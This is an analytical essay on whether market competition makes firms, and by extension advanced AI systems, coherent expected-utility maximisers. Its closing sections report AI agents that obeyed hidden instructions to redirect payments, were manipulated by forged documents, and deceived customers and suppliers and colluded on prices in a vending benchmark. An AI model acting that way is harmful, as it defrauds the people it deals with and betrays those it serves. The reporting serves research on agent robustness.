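Competition can also eliminate a good method before its benefits appear. Daniel Levinthal and Hart Posen modelled companies that either develop one part of the business first, such as technology, or develop technology, manufacturing and marketing together. Companies that concentrate on one part improve faster at first, so more of them survive the early rounds. But among the survivors, the companies that developed everything together do better on average.

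### How long failure would take

Competition is very slow to weed out firms whose mistakes cause only small losses. Suppose chains that set the right price in each store start with 10% of the market and grow 2% faster each year than the rest. If no other chain copies them, they will need about 220 years to reach 90%. The median food chain lost about 1.6% of revenue from uniform pricing, so displacing such chains through faster growth alone would take far longer than most retailers last.

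In simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, summarised in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, competition among organisations also took a very long time to settle. A weaker strategy often survived if enough organisations had adopted it early. Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens showed that the firms that last longest may even be less skilled than those that failed, if luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme.

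Productivity differences between businesses suggest that failure does not weed out many of the less efficient ones. Chad Syverson found that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity ranking makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Some of that gap will reflect product differences and measurement error, but the less productive plants were still operating.

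### When traders with wrong beliefs lose their money

Friedman's argument looks stronger in financial markets, because money passes directly from people who bet badly to people who bet well. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni proved a version of it for complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible future state. If traders are equally patient and some of them predict accurately, those who keep predicting badly eventually lose almost all their share of wealth.

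Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin once a year. One puts the chance of heads at 50% and the other at 60%. If both have logarithmic utility, each divides his wealth between heads and tails in proportion to his beliefs. Each head then multiplies the ratio of the mistaken trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 0.96, so after 50 of each it has fallen to 13% of its starting value.

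This happens if both traders save at the same rate. If the accurate trader instead spends 5% of her wealth each year and the mistaken one spends 2%, his relative wealth nearly triples over the same century.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved the general result in 2006. In a complete market whose total resources stay within fixed limits, a trader's survival depends on

s = ln β − Σ p(θ) ln(p(θ)/q(θ)),

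where β is the weight the trader gives next year relative to this one, p(θ) is the true probability of state θ, q(θ) is the trader's estimate, and the sum runs over all states. The sum measures how wrong the estimates are, and is zero if they are right. A trader with a lower s than somebody else in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. In the example, the accurate trader's score is −0.051 and the patient, mistaken trader's is −0.041, so he takes over the market. Attitudes to risk don't appear in the formula.

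Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, accurate traders may lose to mistaken ones even if everyone is equally patient. If nobody can bet on the coin, being wrong about it costs a trader nothing. Another mistaken belief, such as expecting too much from an investment, might make him save more, and the extra saving can outweigh his losses.

Leonid Kogan, Stephen Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield showed in 2006 that traders can also affect prices after losing almost all their wealth. An overconfident trader may have bet so heavily on some unlikely future that he would own much of the economy's wealth if it occurred. The price of a claim that pays out in that future then depends partly on him, even if he becomes poor in the more likely ones.

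These theorems are about accuracy and saving, and only indirectly about coherence. The trader who puts the chance of heads at 60% and tails at 40% has consistent beliefs, so no Dutch book would work on him. He loses because the coin is fair. A patient trader can be equally wrong and get rich, so wealth doesn't show that beliefs are accurate. The theorems also don't cover people with circular preferences, because the traders in these models all maximise expected utility.

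### Fourth down

Cases in sport are better documented because every team records its decisions and results. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can kick at the goal for three points, kick the ball far down the field, or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. If it goes for it and fails, the other team gets the ball at that spot.

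David Romer's 2006 study used play-by-play records from the 1998 to 2000 seasons to estimate how many points possession was worth at each place on the field. In one example, a team is on fourth down, two yards from the opponent's goal line. A kick is almost certain to score three points. A touchdown is worth about seven points and has about a three in seven chance, so the two choices score the same on average. Going for the touchdown is clearly better, however, because a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, whereas after a successful kick the opponent would start much further forward.

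Romer looked at first quarters, when teams have little reason to do anything but maximise points. By his estimates, teams should have gone for it on 1,068 of 2,672 fourth downs, or 40%. They went for it on about 4%. He calculated that better decisions would bring a team roughly one extra win every three seasons.

Coaches barely changed their fourth-down decisions for years. In the mid-2010s, teams still went for it on only about one in eight fourth downs, counting all four quarters. By 2021 they did so on about one in five, and the rate has stayed near or above that level since. Part of this large increase may reflect better passing, which makes going for it more attractive.

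The error Romer identified would have been almost impossible for teams to detect from their results. If every game were a coin toss, a team's total over a 16-game season would typically differ from the average by about two wins. An improvement of a third of a win per season would take about 140 seasons to stand out clearly from chance. To find the error, someone had to measure the value of each decision separately.

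Fear of blame probably delayed the change further. Alchian had observed that people who imitate others avoid making innovations that become "inexcusable" if they fail. In November 2009, Bill Belichick, the coach of the New England Patriots, went for it late in a game his team was winning. The attempt failed, the Patriots lost by a point, and commentators attacked the decision, although several statistical analyses supported it. A coach who kicked and then lost would have attracted far less criticism. Like the cautious employees at BP, coaches who kicked may have been sensibly protecting their jobs.

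Business failure played no part, because the league doesn't relegate its worst teams, shares much of its revenue among all its teams, and gives the worst ones the first choice of new players.

### Getting on base

In baseball, on-base percentage measures how often a batter reaches base safely, including by a walk, which is awarded when the pitcher throws four bad balls. Slugging percentage rewards long hits and ignores walks. Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer estimated in 2006 that a point of on-base percentage contributed about twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, but from 2000 to 2003 clubs paid considerably more for slugging.

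The Oakland Athletics took advantage of this. In 2002 they won 103 games, as many as the New York Yankees, with about a third of the payroll. In 2003 Michael Lewis described their methods in *Moneyball*. In the 2004 salary data, Hakes and Sauer found that the reward for getting on base had jumped above the reward for slugging. Other clubs had also hired executives from Oakland, so they didn't have to work out the method from the book.

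A baseball club can profit by trading with clubs that undervalue walks. Suppose clubs pay $2 million for a player whose slugging adds one win but only $1 million for a player whose walks add one win. A club that notices can sell the slugger, buy the player who draws walks and keep $1 million while winning as many games as before. As more clubs do this, the price of players who draw walks rises. Salaries can therefore adjust even if most clubs continue to undervalue walks.

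When a football coach kicked too often on fourth down, his opponents gained a little without doing anything, but they could not exploit the mistake any further. To correct it, the team had to change its own decisions in front of a crowd. A baseball executive, by contrast, could quietly sign an unfashionable player and let the season's results justify the choice.

The contrast in speed depends on the starting date we choose. Branch Rickey, who ran the Pittsburgh Pirates, argued for on-base percentage in *Life* magazine in 1954, half a century before salaries adjusted. *The Hidden Game of Football* argued for going for it more often on fourth down in 1988. In both sports, the idea spread much faster once a club had visibly won with it. Fourth-down attempts rose most steeply after the Philadelphia Eagles won the 2017 season's championship with a bold approach that included a fourth-down touchdown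 in the final. It is hard to say how much of the rise was imitation, since teams were also hiring more analysts at the time.

### Badly managed firms that stay in business

Most firms don't have a league table or a public record of every decision. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as whether it tracked its production and how it dealt with poor performers. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak, and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

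Competition might raise the average score by closing bad firms or by making managers try harder. English public hospitals help separate these explanations because badly run ones rarely go out of business. Bloom, Van Reenen, Carol Propper and Stephan Seiler reported in 2015 that a hospital with an additional rival nearby was better managed and had fewer deaths from heart attacks. To reduce the risk that good management had caused the competition, they used differences in competition that arose because governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies. Pressure from rivals can therefore improve an organisation even when it faces little threat of bankruptcy.

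In a later survey of about 35,000 American factories, published in 2019, Bloom and colleagues found that around 40% of the variation in management practices was between factories of the same firm. Selection among firms can do little to remove these differences, because a company can use profits from its well-managed factories to keep its badly managed ones open.

To test why firms don't adopt better management practices, Bloom and colleagues gave large Indian textile firms free consulting, which raised productivity by 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't heard of the practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable. When researchers returned about eight years later, the factories had dropped roughly half the practices they had adopted, often after a change of manager, but were still better managed than factories that had received less help. If good practices lapse like this, a firm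 may survive because of one and later lose it.

A well-managed firm can be incoherent. Managers who track a factory's output will notice some losses sooner, but they can still use one discount rate for every project.

### One mistake or all of them?

| Route | Speed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A few rounds in experiments, but years in some markets | The decision that produced the feedback |
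| Imitation | About a season for baseball salaries after *Moneyball*, and over a decade for fourth downs after Romer's first estimates | The practice that others copy |
| Business failure | Potentially centuries for a loss of 1–2% of revenue | Everything the failed firm did |

Learning is fast when a loss is large, frequent and easy to trace to one decision, but it tends to correct only that decision. For example, experimental subjects learned how to answer the questions that cost them money, and grid operators banned one trick at a time.

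Imitation can spread a correction to firms that never suffered the loss, but it also spreads mistakes. Alchian listed conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios among the rules that firms copy from successful rivals. Copying such a rule makes firms more alike, and if the rule is inconsistent, it leaves no better-run competitor that might have exposed the problem.

Football teams have become bolder on fourth down, where they used to be too cautious, but Cade Massey and Richard Thaler found that they also greatly overvalued the earliest draft picks compared with slightly later ones. Correcting the first mistake gives a team no reason to notice the second, because different people make the two decisions and use different evidence.

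Of the three, only business failure removes all of a firm's preferences at once. Whether a firm fails depends on its total profit, so a consistent firm with an expensive factory may close before an inconsistent one with a cheap factory. The replacement may also hire the failed firm's managers, buy its equipment and copy the industry's usual pricing rules, in which case the old inconsistencies will survive.

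## What does this record imply for the claim that advanced AI will be coherent?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to become far more coherent than any company, partly because an AI system that could edit its own code might replace all its preferences and keep working. Business failure removes all of a firm's preferences at once, but it also ends the firm. The history of firms and markets gives only limited support to the researchers' expectation. It suggests that exploitation will make AI systems more consistent in dealings where others can profit from their mistakes, but will leave many other inconsistencies in place. Firms are weaker evidence of how an AI system would change itself, because no firm can rewrite itself as thoroughly as software might.

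### From money pumps to superintelligence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, clarify their goals and represent those goals as a utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

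- An agent whose choices don't maximise any expected utility will sometimes give up things it values for nothing.
- A sufficiently advanced AI system won't do that.
- A sufficiently advanced AI system will therefore act as if it maximises expected utility.

Thornley's work on incomplete preferences already casts doubt on the first premise. Firms and markets mostly bear on the second.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about his paper, Omohundro gave his reasons for the second premise. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and energy driving in circles, even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Competition and natural selection remove some of this waste, but they can only act on "behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting". He argued that a self-improving AI system would also look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited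 yet, and would remove them if that didn't take too many resources.

Omohundro's argument therefore predicts much of what happened to firms. If competitors correct only what they can exploit, supermarkets will go on charging one price in every store. Such examples support his view of markets, but they don't show that an AI system would do any better.

Yudkowsky's main example also has no exploiter. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives for less money by switching. An administrator who always makes such improvements will act roughly as if he puts a single price on a life, even if he would hate to say what it is.

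Some people who accept the argument conclude that advanced AI will be fully coherent. A more cautious conclusion, common among AI safety researchers, is that an advanced system will have no incoherence that humans could use against it, for instance to shut it down. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that there is some pressure towards coherence, but does not settle how strong that pressure is.

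### Full coherence

No firm described here was close to fully coherent, although many had expert staff, good data and strong rivals. The median food chain lost an estimated 1.6% of its revenue by ignoring differences between its stores, and underwriters at one insurance company quoted very different prices for the same case. If competitive pressure alone made firms coherent, we would expect at least the larger of these mistakes to have disappeared.

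An AI system would also need computation to make its preferences coherent. If it had to choose among plans that differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million plans and about 550 billion pairs to compare. The system could avoid circular preferences by giving each plan a score, but it would then have to work out what every combination of features is worth. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation.

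The same effort might be more useful elsewhere. A system that satisfies all four axioms can still buy worthless shares from someone who knows more about the company, or give in to a threat. A developer who wants it to stop losing money may do better by improving its forecasts. Similarly, a grocery chain that can save 3% of its revenue through better warehouses has good reason to improve those before its prices.

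A system with circular preferences may also object to having them made consistent. Suppose an AI purchasing manager can design its own successor and, like the manufacturer that bought castings, prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder. A successor that consistently ranked Alder first, Birch second and Cedar third would pay 2,000 to switch from Cedar to Alder. The original prefers Cedar to Alder, so it would see this as paying for a worse option. Any other consistent ranking would also reverse at least one of the original's preferences.

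An agent also can't tell from a loss alone what to change. A system that has paid 6,000 to go round the circle of suppliers could conclude that its preferences need fixing. It could also conclude, as AI Impacts points out, that losing the money was good, because each exchange that led to the loss was good. *AI prediction case study 5* makes a more general objection to Omohundro. The expected-utility theorem shows that other agents could exploit an incoherent system, but it doesn't directly follow that the system will feel driven to become coherent.

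### No incoherence that humans can exploit

The record of firms and markets gives more support to this version of the claim. Traders closed price gaps within seconds when both sides of a trade were certain to pay the same amount and traders got their money back quickly. California's grid operator banned one trick the day after losing $54,000 to it. If people could repeatedly take money from an AI system by the same simple method, its owner would probably stop them.

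But the owner might stop the exploitation without making the system any more consistent. A shop that sells through an AI agent could limit customers to one discount each, or have a person approve large orders. Firms and public bodies mostly responded to exploitation this way. An AI system could also become very hard to exploit by refusing most offers, even if its preferences remained as inconsistent as before.

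Yudkowsky adds that a powerful AI system will look coherent to us even if it isn't. He argues that if it goes in circles only because avoiding them is too hard to compute, people won't be able to spot the circles either. Experience with firms gives some reason to doubt this, because an outsider can sometimes find an inconsistency in an organisation that is far more capable overall. The economists who found the pricing mistakes of American retailers would probably have run a supermarket badly, but they had years of sales records and time to study one question. A superintelligent system would presumably check its own records much more carefully than a retailer does, so the comparison may be of limited use.

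Finding an inconsistency also doesn't give an outsider power over the system. Economists know that food chains charge the wrong prices, but they can't profit from it. A person who discovered that an AI system valued two similar projects inconsistently might have no way to exploit that either.

### Some force towards coherence

The evidence best fits the claim that there is some pressure toward coherence. People in laboratories became more consistent after an experimenter took money from them, and small Texas power companies slowly improved their bids.

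Grace also predicts how an incoherent creature would change. On the AI Impacts page, she considers one that will exchange a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it sells red balls for ten and buys them back for fifteen, it loses five blue balls each time. She expects it to settle on a single rate, such as twelve, rather than develop some strange new goal that would also make its behaviour consistent. It would then waste less and pursue its existing goals more effectively.

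The cases from sport support her. Baseball clubs and football teams wanted to win both before and after they corrected their mistakes, and they became better at it. Drug companies also became better, in a way, at pursuing their existing aims when they responded to resellers by making resale harder. None of these organisations acquired new aims by becoming more consistent.

Selection among AI systems could add to the pressure toward coherence. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that less coherent systems will struggle to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly in training. Food chains that grew 2% faster than their rivals each year would need about 220 years to take over most of their market. If the same advantage applied to versions of an AI system that replaced one another every week, the change would take a little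 over four years.

### Where AI could outpace firms

Developers don't have to wait for customers to choose between versions, because they can test the versions themselves. Suppose a system completes 50% of its tasks and a more consistent version would complete 51%. After about 20,000 attempts by each version, the difference would be roughly twice as large as the typical random error. A developer might run those tests in a day. A football team that improved its fourth-down decisions would have needed about 140 seasons to see the benefit clearly in its record.

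Tests have the same limitation as profits, however, because they measure the whole system. A new version that writes better code but has less consistent preferences about money may still score higher, and the inconsistency will spread with that version.

Once developers correct a mistake in an AI system, they can give every user the corrected version. In the Indian textile factories, improvements often lapsed after a manager left. A correction to software stays in place when staff leave, although later training might undo it.

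Copying also raises the cost of any remaining mistakes. If a flaw loses 10p in each conversation, an employee who has 50 conversations a day loses £5 and may never notice, while an AI system that has a million loses £100,000. Someone who discovers the flaw can use it against every copy, so exploiters have more reason to look for it and the owner has more reason to fix it.

Internal politics might also be less of an obstacle to coherence in an AI system than in a firm. The American airline's three departments could gain little by correcting their errors separately. One designer could in principle give an AI system a single set of aims and the authority to apply them everywhere. But developers train the same model to do several things, such as pleasing users and following rules, and many products combine several models. Omohundro himself said that irrationality in a whole system often comes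 from conflict between parts that are each rational, as happened between the betting firm's two desks.

The largest disagreement is about gains that nobody else has an interest in pointing out. Firms were slowest to correct the mistake of missing such gains, while Soares expects capable agents to take them. He could fairly answer that supermarket managers aren't capable enough to test his claim. An AI system that regularly searched its own decisions for waste, without waiting for a loss or a complaint, would be much better evidence for his claim than anything a firm has done.

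### Who would pump a superintelligence?

Sceptics in online discussions have asked who could exploit a system much more intelligent than its opponents. To run a money pump, the broker who sold castings contracts had to know the manufacturer's preferences and control its access to all three suppliers. A person is unlikely to have these advantages over a superintelligent system, which could also work out that it was being exploited.

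The most plausible exploiters of an inconsistent AI are financial markets and other AI systems of similar ability. But an AI could learn to trade shares carefully and remain inconsistent about everything else. Professional traders, whose work keeps prices consistent, were more easily deterred from good bets by small losses than students were.

A world with many capable AI systems might not increase the pressure to be coherent much either. In Laibson and Yariv's model, traders bid against one another until the inconsistent consumer loses nothing. If several AI systems noticed the same inconsistency in another system, their competition to exploit it could protect that system in the same way. A single powerful system that controlled its access to something it needed would be a greater threat.

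The sceptics' question has less force against the examples of Omohundro's drivers and Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, because both lose something even when no one exploits them. If an AI system wastes a tenth of its computing time undoing its own work, it has a reason to stop even with no one around to exploit it. But it still has to notice the waste and find it less trouble to fix than to tolerate. Companies that used one discount rate for every division often didn't notice the resulting losses or didn't find them worth the trouble of fixing.

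### Are more intelligent things more coherent?

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested the link between intelligence and coherence by asking 14 scientists he knew for their opinions. Four drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour. No one ranked both qualities, and the judges didn't know his hypothesis.

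Within each group, including organisations, the judges who ranked entities by coherence gave lower ranks to those that the other judges thought more intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory of intelligence, and concluded that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly.

Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that his survey measures impressions. The judges agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have meant the same thing by it. People may also find an intelligent creature's aims harder to recognise. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. At least one judge ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual human, because organisations consist of humans.

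*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey neat but finds the arguments too weak for the conclusions. It recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, since a less coherent system can have more influence. A firm of ten people that devotes 90% of its effort to one aim has the equivalent of nine people working on it, while a firm of 100,000 that devotes 20% has the equivalent of 20,000. Sohl-Dickstein made the same point about effectiveness, and thought researchers should measure effectiveness directly.

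He also proposed checking whether institutions that have survived longer are more coherent than others of the same intelligence, which would bear directly on whether competition makes organisations coherent. A good study would need a better measure of coherence than a friend's opinion, and would have to account for the luck that keeps some firms alive.

### Repeating the same question

A later study measured the behaviour of AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

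error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. In the study, "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is zero if a model always makes the same mistake, and one if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Underwriters who quote $9,500 half the time and $16,700 the other half for a customer who costs $13,100 are exactly right on average, so all their error is variance and their error-incoherence is one. A supermarket chain that charges $1.66 every week for a jar of sauce that should cost $1.82 has an error-incoherence of zero. The manufacturer that goes round the same circle of suppliers whenever a broker asks also has an error-incoherence of zero, so this measure of unreliable behaviour can miss a money pump entirely.

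Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how the models would behave in safety-related situations. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

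The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, but the researchers describe that trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error), which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

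Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 would leave about a thirty-second of it. An insurer could similarly reduce its pricing errors by averaging quotes from several underwriters. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't send 32 different emails to a supplier and then average the results.

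Hägele and colleagues take their findings as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their measure of incoherence ignores how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost always right, but nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent. The critic also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

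One of the researchers replied that some of the criticism was fair and that parts of the text had overstated what the results implied for AI safety. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The researchers ran the study in the summer of 2025, so it can't show whether later models follow the same pattern.

In the discussion below the critique, one reader proposed a definition of coherence much closer to money pumps. Under this definition, an entity is less coherent the more arbitrage opportunities there are between its own activities, and the more it could gain from small rearrangements of its parts. The reader thought that Google is less coherent by this standard now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. If that is right, growth has created inconsistencies faster than Google has removed them, and an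 AI system that keeps acquiring new abilities could have the same problem.

### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

AI systems have also begun to run small businesses, where people can try to exploit them. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. It began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*.

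The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* lists low prices and discounts as two of the main causes of the loss. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius stocked up on them and, like the lorry dealer, sold them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

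These losses don't prove that Claudius had circular preferences, because some customers misled it, and a coherent shopkeeper can also be misled. But a factual mistake doesn't easily explain why Claudius resumed the discounts after accepting the argument against them. Its training to be helpful probably conflicted with its instruction to make a profit, much as two departments with different aims can lead a company to set inconsistent prices.

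Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase that December. Newer models ran the shop, with better tools for tracking what each item had cost. Anthropic also required Claudius to check the cost and delivery time of a new product before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic tried a second AI agent as chief executive, with less success. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for generous treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Reducing discounts had shifted some of the generosity to refunds and credits. A similar shift happened when grid operators banned one kind of bid at a time.

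Outsiders exploited the system more than Anthropic's own staff did. The Wall Street Journal installed a version in its newsroom and described the results in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025). Reporters persuaded the AI shopkeeper to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away a PlayStation. When a chief executive agent tried to restore order, a reporter forged documents saying the board had suspended the agent's powers.

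### Markets full of agents

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers built a simulated market where AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents, for example with false credentials or instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but hidden instructions led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

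The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. An agent whose choice of restaurant depends on the order in which offers arrive isn't ranking the restaurants consistently. Businesses in such a market would have good reason to spend money on speed, as trading firms did between Chicago and New York.

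In Vending-Bench 2, a longer task from Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending business for a year. Some suppliers ask for inflated prices or try to change a deal after agreeing to it, so the model has to bargain and look for alternatives. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro.

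Opus 4.6 mostly avoided Claudius's excessive generosity. It promised refunds to customers and didn't pay them, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and arranged with competing shops to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. This is roughly the change that Grace predicted, since the model pursued its goal with less waste and conflict. But the test supplied the goal, so it can't show whether a system with several conflicting aims would settle on one by itself.
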